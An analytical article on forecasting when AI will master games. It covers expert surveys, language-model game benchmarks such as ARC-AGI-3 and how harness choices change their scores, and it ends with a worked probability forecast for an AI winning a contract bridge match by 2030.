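*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers, mostly in late 2019, and found that they expected several milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. The paper also notes a problem with scoring forecasts by a fixed date. A forecaster who gives a high probability to an event happening by 7 July gets a bad score if it happens on 14 July, even though the forecast was nearly right. Similarly, the Maastricht forecast for awari counts as a miss even though it was off by only two years.

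In 2022 Grace repeated the 2016 questions with a mostly new group. Alexander compares the two sets of answers:

| Task | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 8 |
| Go with human-sized training | 2024.5 | 2032 | 7.5 |
| Random computer game | 2026 | 2032 | 6 |
| Atari after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | 6 |
| StarCraft II | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |
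| Explaining moves | 2026 | 2031 | 5 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |

The 2022 group predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in five years, but Pluribus had already beaten elite professionals in 2019, exactly when the 2016 group expected. Some of the 2022 group may have assumed that the question meant something harder, since AI had already done this. But that doesn't explain why they did no better on tasks that ChatGPT achieved a few months after the survey, because AI hadn't yet done those when they answered.

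Alexander suspects that people tend to name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem's difficulty, whatever year it is. If they did only this, every forecast date would have moved by six years, the gap between the surveys. The median shift was three years across all 32 tasks, but the average was 5.3 years for the eight game tasks. The researchers therefore gave nearly the same number of years for games, on average, in both surveys, and their accurate 2016 forecast for poker may have been partly luck.

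### Capability, wording or effort?

A forecast can miss because the problem was harder or easier than expected, because the question was ambiguous, or because nobody seriously tried. The table brings the game questions from the 2016 survey up to date:

| Task | Position in 2026 | Main reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | achieved in 2019, in cash games rather than a tournament | no gap |
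| Angry Birds | no clear win over the best humans appears to exist | capability, and perhaps effort |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar never met the full conditions, and DeepMind moved on after 2019 | wording and effort |
| Atari after 20 minutes | no published program appears to have done it | capability |
| Go with human-sized training | no published program appears to have done it | effort, and perhaps capability |
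| All Atari games | probably feasible since 2020 | wording |
| Random computer game | depends on general-purpose models | still open |
| Explaining moves | counted as achieved in 2022 on weak evidence | wording |

Angry Birds is the best candidate for a case where the researchers were simply wrong about what AI could do. It was among the tasks they expected soonest in both 2016 and 2022, and the only one on which Alexander found the 2016 group wrong at 90% confidence. A player has to predict how a pile of blocks will collapse, which may be harder for a program than it looks. But the main attempts have come from a small academic competition, so nobody knows how well a large laboratory's program could play.

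For Go, the survey question assumed that the best players have played about 50,000 games. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million, about 100 times as many. Self-play games are easy to generate, so a laboratory that wants a strong Go program has little reason to limit their number. The survey question was about what would be feasible, not what anyone would do, so the lack of a strong program trained on only 50,000 games does not prove the forecast wrong, though it also means the forecast cannot be confirmed.

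Effort also helps to explain the Othello forecast. The search for the 2023 proof took about 1,300 core-years, not much more than the roughly 900 used on limit hold'em by 2015. So a determined group could probably have run the search several years before Takizawa published his proof, if it had found his method.

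## Can general-purpose AI models play games they were not built for?

Nearly every program described so far learned one game by practising on a simulator of it. Ataraxos, for example, finished 163 million games of Stratego in training before it played Niemeijer. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are large language models. They learn mainly by predicting text and can then do many kinds of task. To test one on a game, researchers either explain the rules in text or let the model discover them by playing. The same model has to play every game, without practising on a simulator first.

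Outsiders can't fully check that last condition. The models' training data includes a great deal about chess and poker, and a company could train its model on games that resemble a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, found signs that Gemini 3 was familiar with its earlier tests, which used grids of numbers that stood for colours. Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the name of the test or which number meant which colour. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data.

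### Kaggle's Game Arena

Google DeepMind and the data-science website Kaggle launched Game Arena in August 2025 to compare general-purpose models by having them play each other. Its first event was a chess knockout for eight models, with four games per match. The models received each position as text, without a list of legal moves, and lost the game if they repeatedly failed to name a legal move. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. If the two were equally strong and never drew, o3 would win all four games one time in 16, so the result is weak evidence of a difference between them.

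In February 2026 Game Arena added two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and Werewolf. In Werewolf, a majority of villagers must identify a small group of werewolves who know each other, as the good players must find the evil ones in Avalon (Kaggle, *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves*, 2026). Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as the top two on the Werewolf leaderboard dated 22 January 2026. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* says they lead all the rankings, but this may cover only chess and Werewolf, because Google had scheduled the final poker leaderboard for 4 February. These standings also predate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and other strong models from later in 2026.

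Rankings like these only compare language models with one another, so the leader could still be a weak player by human standards. They can also reflect skills other than strategy. When language models played 6,482 games of Codenames, a word game with strict rules for giving clues, 38.6% of the games contained errors. The ranking therefore partly measured which models could follow the rules. In 6,214 games of Secret Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, the error rate was 50.3%.

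### Poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy

Comparisons with specialist programs are more informative, and the specialists have done better so far. In 2026 the poker-training company GTO Wizard tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models at two-player no-limit hold'em against its own program, which had already beaten Slumbot. The company used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. Newer models did much better than older ones, but all were still far weaker than the specialist.

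*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 language models on Hanabi. The strongest averaged a little over 15 points out of 25, and only when the researchers' software worked out what each hint implied about the cards. The human pairs in Fukushima and colleagues' sample averaged 18.5, and Ataraxos averages more than 24 at every team size.

For Diplomacy, the clearest comparison comes from DipLLM (2025), an existing language model that was trained further on the game and so was no longer general-purpose. It beat Cicero in the version without negotiation. In the same year, Alexander Duffy and colleagues built software that lets unmodified models play the full game, including negotiation. Those models mostly played each other, so the results don't show how they would do against Cicero or strong humans.

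All these tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

### ARC-AGI-3: finding the rules by playing

Chess and poker can't show whether a model can learn a game it has never read about. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore built ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new single-player games. Each shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

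The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its own competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, not on how long it thinks. For each completed level, it is roughly

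(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is roughly the median number for people who completed the level. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person earns (1/10)² = 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼) / 15 ≈ 47%.

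An earlier preview with six games shows why the foundation counts actions. The preview ranked programs by how many levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, enough to explore many simple levels by trial and error. A program that did this would score almost nothing under the final rules.

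Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

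### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best model at the release in March 2026 scored 0.50%. Scores rose quickly over the next six months:

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | public | 38.3% |
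| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | semi-private | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC-AGI-3, it turns each screen into text, controls how much of the earlier play the model receives, and carries out the action the model chooses.

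A harness can also contain advice about how to play, which makes a score hard to interpret. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over reliably to new games, and it excluded them from its official results.

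The Standard harness contains no such advice, but OpenAI found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out much of the game again before each move. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

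ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The Provider Adapter uses the same two kinds of memory feature. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
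| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory helped far more than extra reasoning. Memory may also explain why Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort when using the Standard harness. A model that can't reason privately may write more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps for the next turn.

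The 62.7% score is evidence of progress between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were given the same test under the same conditions. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it, so it can't be compared with other models' Standard scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% for this reason, and admits that TNW had made it too.

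Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. These warnings don't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which preserves the model's own reasoning and summaries but doesn't supply a strategy. 99.9% is arguably the more relevant figure for judging whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, since human testers also remember their recent reasoning.

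With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that ARC Prize had confirmed a score of 100%, but did not name the harness. The gain over September would be 0.1 points if the model used the adapter, or 37 points if it used the Standard harness.

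### Did the models learn to learn?

The early scores probably understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can discover rules through play, rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.40%. This suggests that spatial reasoning was a large part of the difficulty. People were more efficient than models on the original games, but *DiG-bench* did not find this advantage on the text versions. However, the text versions could not reproduce all of the original puzzles.

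Some of the later gains may have come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's improvement, and describes targeted training as a plausible cause. Memorisation is unlikely because the games are private, but a developer could still train a model on many imitations of them. Even so, a model that solves nearly every private game must be able to learn rules that are new to it, at least within this format.

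The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, wait for the player to act and have no opponent who adapts, so the benchmark doesn't test bluffing or measure how exploitable a model's play would be.

Commercial games also provide some evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and has beaten a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. These are individual successes without a human comparison, so they don't show whether AI can play a random computer game as well as a novice, as the 2016 survey asked.

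### The League of Legends challenge

Real-time games are a harder test for models that think for a long time before each move. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would try to beat the best human team at League of Legends, a five-against-five video game similar to Dota 2, in 2026. Musk said Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a person. T1, the reigning world champions, publicly accepted the challenge.

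These limits would address the main objections to AlphaStar's early matches, which were about its speed and its view of the map. No such match appears to have taken place by mid-November 2026, so the challenge is evidence only of what xAI hoped to do.

### Models that build players

A model that can't play a game well may still be able to write a program that does. The program can search thousands of positions before each move and applies the same rules every time, so its results measure the model's skill at programming more than the model's judgement of positions.

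Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in 2025. They gave a language model the rules of a game and examples of play, and it wrote a simulator of the game in Python. A standard search method, such as Monte Carlo tree search, then used the simulator to choose moves. They tested ten games, including four new ones. In nine of the ten, the resulting players did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

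GPT-6 Astra did something similar when the rules were unknown. ARC Prize also tested it with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In the maze game, Astra first wrote a program to navigate, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that these results measure the model and its tools together, since the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

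Two other projects study the same approach in more detail. *Schema* (2026) tests agents that write programs to model unknown games, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) examines which parts of the process matter. Both use the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones and which anyone can study in advance. The foundation does not count public scores as evidence of progress, and it has released a program that gets 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

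Training a player is a further step, because the model has to get self-play working. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave coding agents three hours on consumer hardware to build an AlphaZero-style program for Connect Four. They tested each program against a perfect solver. The first player can always force a win in Connect Four, so a program that moves first and beats the solver has made no decisive mistake. Programs built by Claude Opus 4.7 won in seven of eight trials, while no other agent's programs won more than two.

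This shows that a general-purpose model can reproduce a published method on a small, solved game. Stratego would be a much harder test, because the agent would need a fast simulator, a stable way to learn with hidden information and thousands of GPU-hours. No model appears to have built a top-level player for a game of that size without extensive human help.

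## How can past results be used to forecast the next game?

A forecast for a game that AI hasn't yet mastered has to be based on games that it has. The forecaster can use how long earlier games took to master, how fast playing strength is rising, how fast the compute needed to reach a known result is falling, or which features the new game shares with old ones. Past games provide a rough test of all four methods.

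### Years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Its index page, *Range of human performance*, lists only four games. The last column of the table shows how the estimate changes with other dates given on the same pages.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years | Years with other dates |
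|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 40–56 |
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 | 33–43 |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | 30–49 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 21 | 21 or more |

The start dates are the weakest part. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on an unsourced diagram showing a program rated about 800 in 1957. Another unsourced chart shows a program rated above 1,000 around 1950. The end date is the year Rybka, rated 2,902, passed Kasparov's 2,851. Stopping at Deep Blue's match in 1997 would cut the crossing time to 40 years.

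The evidence for checkers in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* includes a claim that a demonstration of Samuel's program raised IBM's share price. For Go, Grace (2020) used informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The first Go program dates from 1968. For StarCraft, Korzekwa based the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the end date is when AI reached only a high professional level.

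In 2000, a forecaster could have used the times for chess (40 years) and checkers (38 years) to predict the next game. Adding those times to 1987 gives 2025 to 2027 for Go, about ten years too late. Counting from the first Go program instead gives 2006 to 2008, about ten years too early. For StarCraft, the method gives 2036 to 2038, 18 to 20 years too late. These errors are too large for the method to distinguish a forecast of five years from one of fifteen.

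### Extending a line of playing strength

The best chess program's rating rose in a roughly straight line from 1957 to 2020. It went from 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, an average gain of 43 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 3,500 in 2020, and the best program in July 2020 was rated 3,558, according to AI Impacts. The agreement is partly luck, since the first rating has no good source and the later ones come mainly from games between programs. But Levy's extrapolation was also only three years off the date of Deep Blue's win.

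This method needs a long series of ratings on a scale that includes human players. Few games have such a series, and a new technique can break the trend, as AlphaGo's did in Go.

A scaling law predicts how a program will do against other programs, so using one to forecast results against people requires a match between a program and a person to put both on the same scale. Suppose such a match shows that a program is 200 Elo points below the human champion. If strength grew with compute as it did in Hex, by about 500 points for every tenfold increase, the program would need 10^(200/500) ≈ 2.5 times as much compute to catch up. At the rate for Connect Four, about 220 points, it would need 10^(200/220) ≈ 8 times as much. Finding the rate for a new game requires training several programs of different sizes.

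### The falling cost of a known result

Training DeepNash in 2022 would have cost at least $3 million at 2025 rental prices, while Ataraxos cost under $8,000. The cost fell 375-fold in three years, halving about every four months. This drop can't support a serious forecast, because it rests on two programs and most of the saving came from a change of method that may not happen again. If the same rate continued for another three years, training a champion-level Stratego program would cost about $21.

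Chess is a better guide to how this method works. Deep Blue needed special chips in 1997, and programs on ordinary computers did not win clearly against leading players until 2005 and 2006, eight or nine years later. Forecasters can use falling costs to estimate when more people will be able to repeat a result, but not when a first success will happen, because nobody knows what a first success costs until then. Falling costs still help indirectly, since a cheaper method lets more groups try it on other games.

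### Comparing features

The fourth method is to check whether a game has a fast simulator, how much information is hidden, how many players there are, whether the game needs language, and whether the program must work with strangers.

| Game | Fast simulator | Hidden situations per player | Sides | Language | Strangers as partners | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | yes | 1,326 | 2 | no | no | superhuman, 2017 |
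| Six-player no-limit hold'em | yes | 1,326 | 6 | no | no | superhuman, 2019 |
| Stratego | yes | 1.4 × 10³³ | 2 | no | no | superhuman, 2025 |
| Hanabi with copies of itself | yes | own hand | 1 | hints only | no | near the maximum score |
| Hanabi with unknown partners | yes | own hand | 1 | hints only | yes | still open |
| Diplomacy with negotiation | only for the moves | others' orders and plans | 7 | yes | yes | top 10% of a league, 2022 |

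The two games at the bottom both require playing with strangers, and AI has achieved least in them. This fit is weak evidence for the list, because anyone can choose features that fit after seeing the results. Go is a fairer test. In 2010 it would have passed on all five questions: it had a fast simulator, two players, no hidden information, and no need for language or a partner. Yet professionals still beat the best programs easily, because the programs were poor at telling good positions from bad ones, which none of the five questions covers.

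Feature comparison is best at identifying what existing methods can't yet do. It gives an order more readily than a date.

### Which games do researchers attempt?

Easy games dominate the record of crossing times, which distorts all of these methods. Researchers tend to pick games that look within reach, and a game enters the record only after a program succeeds. Suppose researchers began work on ten games in 1985 that would take 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years. By 2026 only the first four would be finished, with an average of 25 years, although the average for all ten is 55. A forecaster who used only the finished games would expect the next success far too soon.

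Many games never get a serious attempt, which also distorts the record. Years without a success make these games look difficult, when the main reason is that teams haven't seriously tried. Prize money influences which games teams choose. In 2026 Pokémon offered $50,000 to the winner of an AI contest for its trading card game and $30,000 to the runner-up, which will attract teams that might otherwise have worked on something else.

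The two distortions have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. It is better to estimate the probability of a serious attempt separately from the probability that such an attempt succeeds.

### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, the written condition that decides whether the event has happened. *Will AI beat top Magic the Gathering human player*, a question on a play-money prediction market, illustrates what can go wrong. The question resolves as yes if an AI wins at least 70% of ten or more games by the end of 2026. The opponent can be anyone who was among the world's top 20 in the past three years, and the games can be in any of the card game's main formats.

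A program exactly as good as its opponent would win at least seven games out of ten with probability

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 17%

If it played a ten-game series against each of 20 such players, the chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.83²⁰ ≈ 98%. The question's wording includes "consistent strength", so a careful judge might reject a single lucky series, but the result would then depend on who was judging.

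The criterion should therefore specify how many attempts the program gets, who the opponents are and how many games they play. It should describe the interface, since changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. It should also limit compute during play and specify whether a specialist program counts or only a general-purpose model. A start date helps too, and another market question, *What is the next major competitive sport*, uses one to exclude any game in which AI was already ahead on 24 February 2024.

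The Generals.io study is a good model for writing forecast questions because Straka and colleagues defined "superhuman" precisely. The program had to rank first in every official weekly standing and under every recalculated rating, score above the uncertainty range of every other player's rating, and be significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans. The recalculation covered 173,776 games among 14,616 players. A forecaster could have copied these conditions into a question before the program played its first game.

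### Contract bridge in 2026

Contract bridge is a good case for a full forecast because it is famous, old and still open. Four players form two partnerships, and each player holds 13 cards. A deal starts with an auction. Each bid names a number of tricks and a trump suit (or no trumps), and the highest bid becomes the contract. One player on the winning side, the declarer, then plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up on the table as the "dummy", while the other pair defends.

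Bids also carry information. Partners can't show each other their cards, so they agree beforehand on what each bid means, and they have to explain these agreements to their opponents.

The auction is hard because so many cards are hidden. During the auction a player sees 13 cards, and the other 39 can be split among the other three hands in 39! / (13!)³ ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁶ ways. Once the dummy is on the table, the declarer sees 26 cards, and the rest can be split between the two defenders in only 26! / (13!)² ≈ 10.4 million ways. In *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games*, Edelkamp (2025) notes that early decisions such as bidding often matter more than skilful play later on. Programs for trick-taking games have based those decisions on statistics from large collections of expert games. His system for the German card game Skat adds millions of self-play games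 to the collection.

People have overrated bridge programs before. In a 1992 book, the champion Zia Mahmood offered a £1 million bet that no program would beat a team of his choice. He withdrew it in 1996 after the program GIB showed expert technique in card-play tests, but in 1999 he beat GIB and several other programs. The Maastricht group's forecast for 2000 was also too high. Pavlicek tested programs every month from 2001 to 2006 on bidding and card-play problems and found them still below human level.

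In matches that a Dutch magazine described in 2005 and 2006, the program Jack lost to seven leading pairs by 385 to 359 IMPs over 196 deals. IMPs (international match points) are a scale that reduces the influence of very large scores. If luck gives a single deal a standard deviation of about 6 IMPs, the standard deviation of the total over 196 deals is 6 × √196 = 84 IMPs, so a 26-IMP loss doesn't show that Jack was weaker. But starting in 2009, the expert Phillip Martin played a long series against Jack and won every contest by a large margin.

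### What NooK's win left out

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI staged a contest in Paris between its program NooK and eight world champions. Brogan's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* reports that the champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, each time as declarer against two robot defenders, and that NooK then played against the same robots. The Telegraph's *How AI Learned to Win at Bridge* gives the final score as 6,147 to 5,238 in NooK's favour, a lead of about 17%.

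The contest had no auction, and neither NooK nor the champions had to defend or cooperate with a partner who could make decisions. Noam Brown, who co-created Libratus and Pluribus, objected that bidding is the hardest part of bridge and that adaptable humans are much harder to play against than a fixed robot. He called bridge "an unsolved challenge" (Vanian, 2022, *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*).

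The fixed robots also make the score hard to interpret. In February 2026 Josh Rosenbluth won an event in which 2,066 people played with and against robots. He told Jessy (2026), in *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual*, that robots require special tactics in both bidding and play. These tactics let him keep up with world-class players who were far better than him in games against people. NooK's lead could likewise reflect a better fit to two particular robots, although 800 deals make it impressive evidence of skill as declarer.

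### How strong are the best robots now?

*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* stated in June 2024 that no AI was known to beat top human bridge players consistently. It added that bridge programs are usually tested against WBridge5, which last won the computer world championship in 2018. In October 2026, the French technology site Clubic still listed bridge among the games that AI had not completely mastered. Its article, *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, mentions that NooK's contest left out the auction.

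Bridge Base Online (BBO), a bridge website, tests its robots by having them replay tournaments people have already played. A robot's score is the share of other players it beats on the same cards, so 50% is average. In BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans*, which appears to date from late 2024, the robot Advanced GIB ranked 141st of 686 (top 21%) in one event with bidding and 86th of 633 (top 14%) in a similar event without it. The two events had different fields of players, but the gap fits the view that bidding is the weaker part of the robot's game.

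These ranks understate how good the robots are. In a free event with 17,549 people and 12 deals, Advanced GIB averaged 61.6% over 2,400 deals and ranked 2,129th. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 100% have a standard deviation of about 29 points per deal, or 29 / √12 ≈ 8.4 points over 12 deals. If all the people had the same average skill, luck alone would put about 1,400 of them above the robot. Even a perfect player would not rank first, so the ranking can't show whether any person is reliably better than the robot.

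In December 2025, BBO moved all its GIB games to GIBBO, a new version based on neural networks, which it called a significant leap forward (BBO, 2025). GIBBO's developer, Lorand Dali, said in a 2026 interview with BBO that he had worked mostly on card play. GIBBO does not seem to have played a match against a leading human team.

### A question about bridge

The forecast below uses this question: will a program win a bridge match against a leading human team by 31 December 2030?

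| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Opponents | four players in two regular partnerships, all finalists in a world team championship since 2022, with prize money that depends on the result |
| Games | 1,000 deals, with bidding and defence; two tables play each deal, and the program holds the opposite cards at the second table |
| Winning margin | at least 0.31 IMPs per deal |
| Attempts | only the first match that the developers announce in advance, for each program |
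| Interface | both sides enter bids and cards on a computer and have the same time |
| Disclosure | the program must explain its bids in writing when opponents ask |
| Compute | one server with up to eight GPUs during play; no limit on training |
| Type of system | specialist programs count; no human help during the match |

The margin is calculated as in poker. If the standard deviation is 6 IMPs per deal, the average over 1,000 deals has a standard deviation of 6 / √1,000 ≈ 0.19, so the margin is 1.64 × 0.19 ≈ 0.31 IMPs per deal. A program exactly as good as the humans would pass about one time in 20, and one with a true advantage of 0.5 IMPs per deal would pass about 84% of the time. At 50 deals a day, the match would take 20 days, as long as Libratus's.

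A program that wins with a code its opponents can't understand would break bridge's disclosure rule. A moderator in the BBO forum thread *improving robots* (2023) wrote that neural networks "don't have specific agreements that can be disclosed to opponents". The moderator added that, as far as they knew, no one had built a neural-network robot that could handle auctions in which both sides bid.

### Applying the four methods

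*Crossing times.* Bridge programs had passed beginner level by 1997, when the first official computer championship took place, and perhaps by about 1985. Adding the times for StarCraft, Go, checkers and chess gives these dates:

| Start | +21 years | +30 years | +38 years | +49 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2006 | 2015 | 2023 | 2034 |
| 1997 | 2018 | 2027 | 2035 | 2046 |

Half of these dates have passed without a success, and only one of the other four falls before the end of 2030. Under a simpler rule of thumb, something that hasn't happened in *t* years has an *s* / (*t* + *s*) chance of happening in the next *s* years. For the next four years, that gives 4 / (29 + 4) ≈ 12% with the later start and 4 / (41 + 4) ≈ 9% with the earlier one.

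The BBO results don't give a usable trend in playing strength. According to BBO, Advanced GIB scored 56.3% in a strong tournament without bidding, finishing 60th of 618. BBO's *AI Evolution in the World of Bridge* gives 54.6% over 960 deals, apparently for the same tournament. In the late-2024 tests, Advanced GIB scored 56.6% in a similar event. The two results for what appears to be one tournament therefore differ by nearly as much as the scores changed over time.

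There is some evidence on compute. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much search helped bridge players whose bidding rules and search methods came from an automated process:

| Search budget | Win rate against the same player without search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60.1% ± 5.1 |
| 200 | 66.7% ± 4.9 |
| 400 | 70.5% ± 7.0 |
| 800 | 72.5% ± 5.3 |
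| 1,600 | 66.5% ± 5.9 |

A straight line through the first four results on the Elo scale would predict about 77% at 1,600. The actual figure was ten percentage points lower, though noise may explain part of the gap. In one of the five runs, the bidding rules kept raising the auction to contracts for all 13 tricks, which then failed. More search during play does not make up for a bad bidding system. With search, this player beat the version without it at least 77.5% of the time, but still lost to WBridge5 by more than 5,000 points per deal.

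No program has achieved the result in bridge, so there is no cost to extrapolate from. But if bridge needed 100 times as much compute as Ataraxos's Stratego run, it would take about 307,000 GPU-hours, or $800,000 at $2.60 an hour. A large company could easily pay this, so lack of interest is a more likely obstacle than the price of compute. When Brown called bridge unsolved in 2022, he added that he wasn't working on it.

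Several features of bridge suggest that the Ataraxos methods could work for it. Bridge is easy to simulate, has two sides, and lets a program partner a copy of itself. The methods did well at Hanabi, which also uses coded information, and at dou dizhu, which also has competing sides. Bridge has too many possible hidden hands for the poker methods, but far fewer hidden possibilities than Stratego. But a bridge program must explain its code and cope with the unfamiliar codes of human opponents, which no Ataraxos test required.

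### An illustrative forecast

The features and the cost suggest that a strong team could probably succeed, while the crossing times mostly reflect how rarely strong teams have tried. Splitting the forecast into three steps separates the chance that a strong team tries from the chance that it succeeds. The numbers are illustrative judgements as of November 2026.

| Step, by the end of 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
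|---|---|---|---|
| A well-funded team makes a serious attempt | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Its program becomes good enough, given an attempt | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| A match on these terms takes place and the program wins, given a good enough program | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| All three | 12% | 25% | 45% |

The first step is fairly likely because training is cheap and coding agents can now do much of the programming. The estimate for the second step allows for the disclosure problem. The third step is the least certain because someone would have to pay four leading players for three weeks, and the official computer championship has not run since 2019. Without the third step, the forecast is a 30% to 64% chance that a program will be good enough, whether or not it ever plays the match.

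A published program that beat WBridge5 by a wide margin with full disclosure would be a good reason to raise the estimate for the second step. An announced match with prize money would raise the estimates for the first and third steps. If neither has happened by the end of 2028, the forecast should fall well below 25%.

### Comparison with open forecasts

Metaculus doesn't appear to have an open question on bridge, so any comparison has to use other contests. The Magic question, *Will AI beat top Magic the Gathering human player*, stood at 18% in a copy from September 2024 and at 10% in July 2025. The closer deadline, rather than growing pessimism, explains most of the fall, since 18% over 27 months becomes about 12% over the remaining 17 or 18 at the same monthly rate. Over four years, the 2025 rate would give about 25%, the same as the middle estimate for bridge. The match is a coincidence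 between two different games, but the bridge estimate is within the range that people have given for a comparable card game.

Expert panels have mostly considered other tasks. The game tasks that Grace's 2022 survey forecast for 2032 involve learning efficiently, which the bridge question doesn't require.

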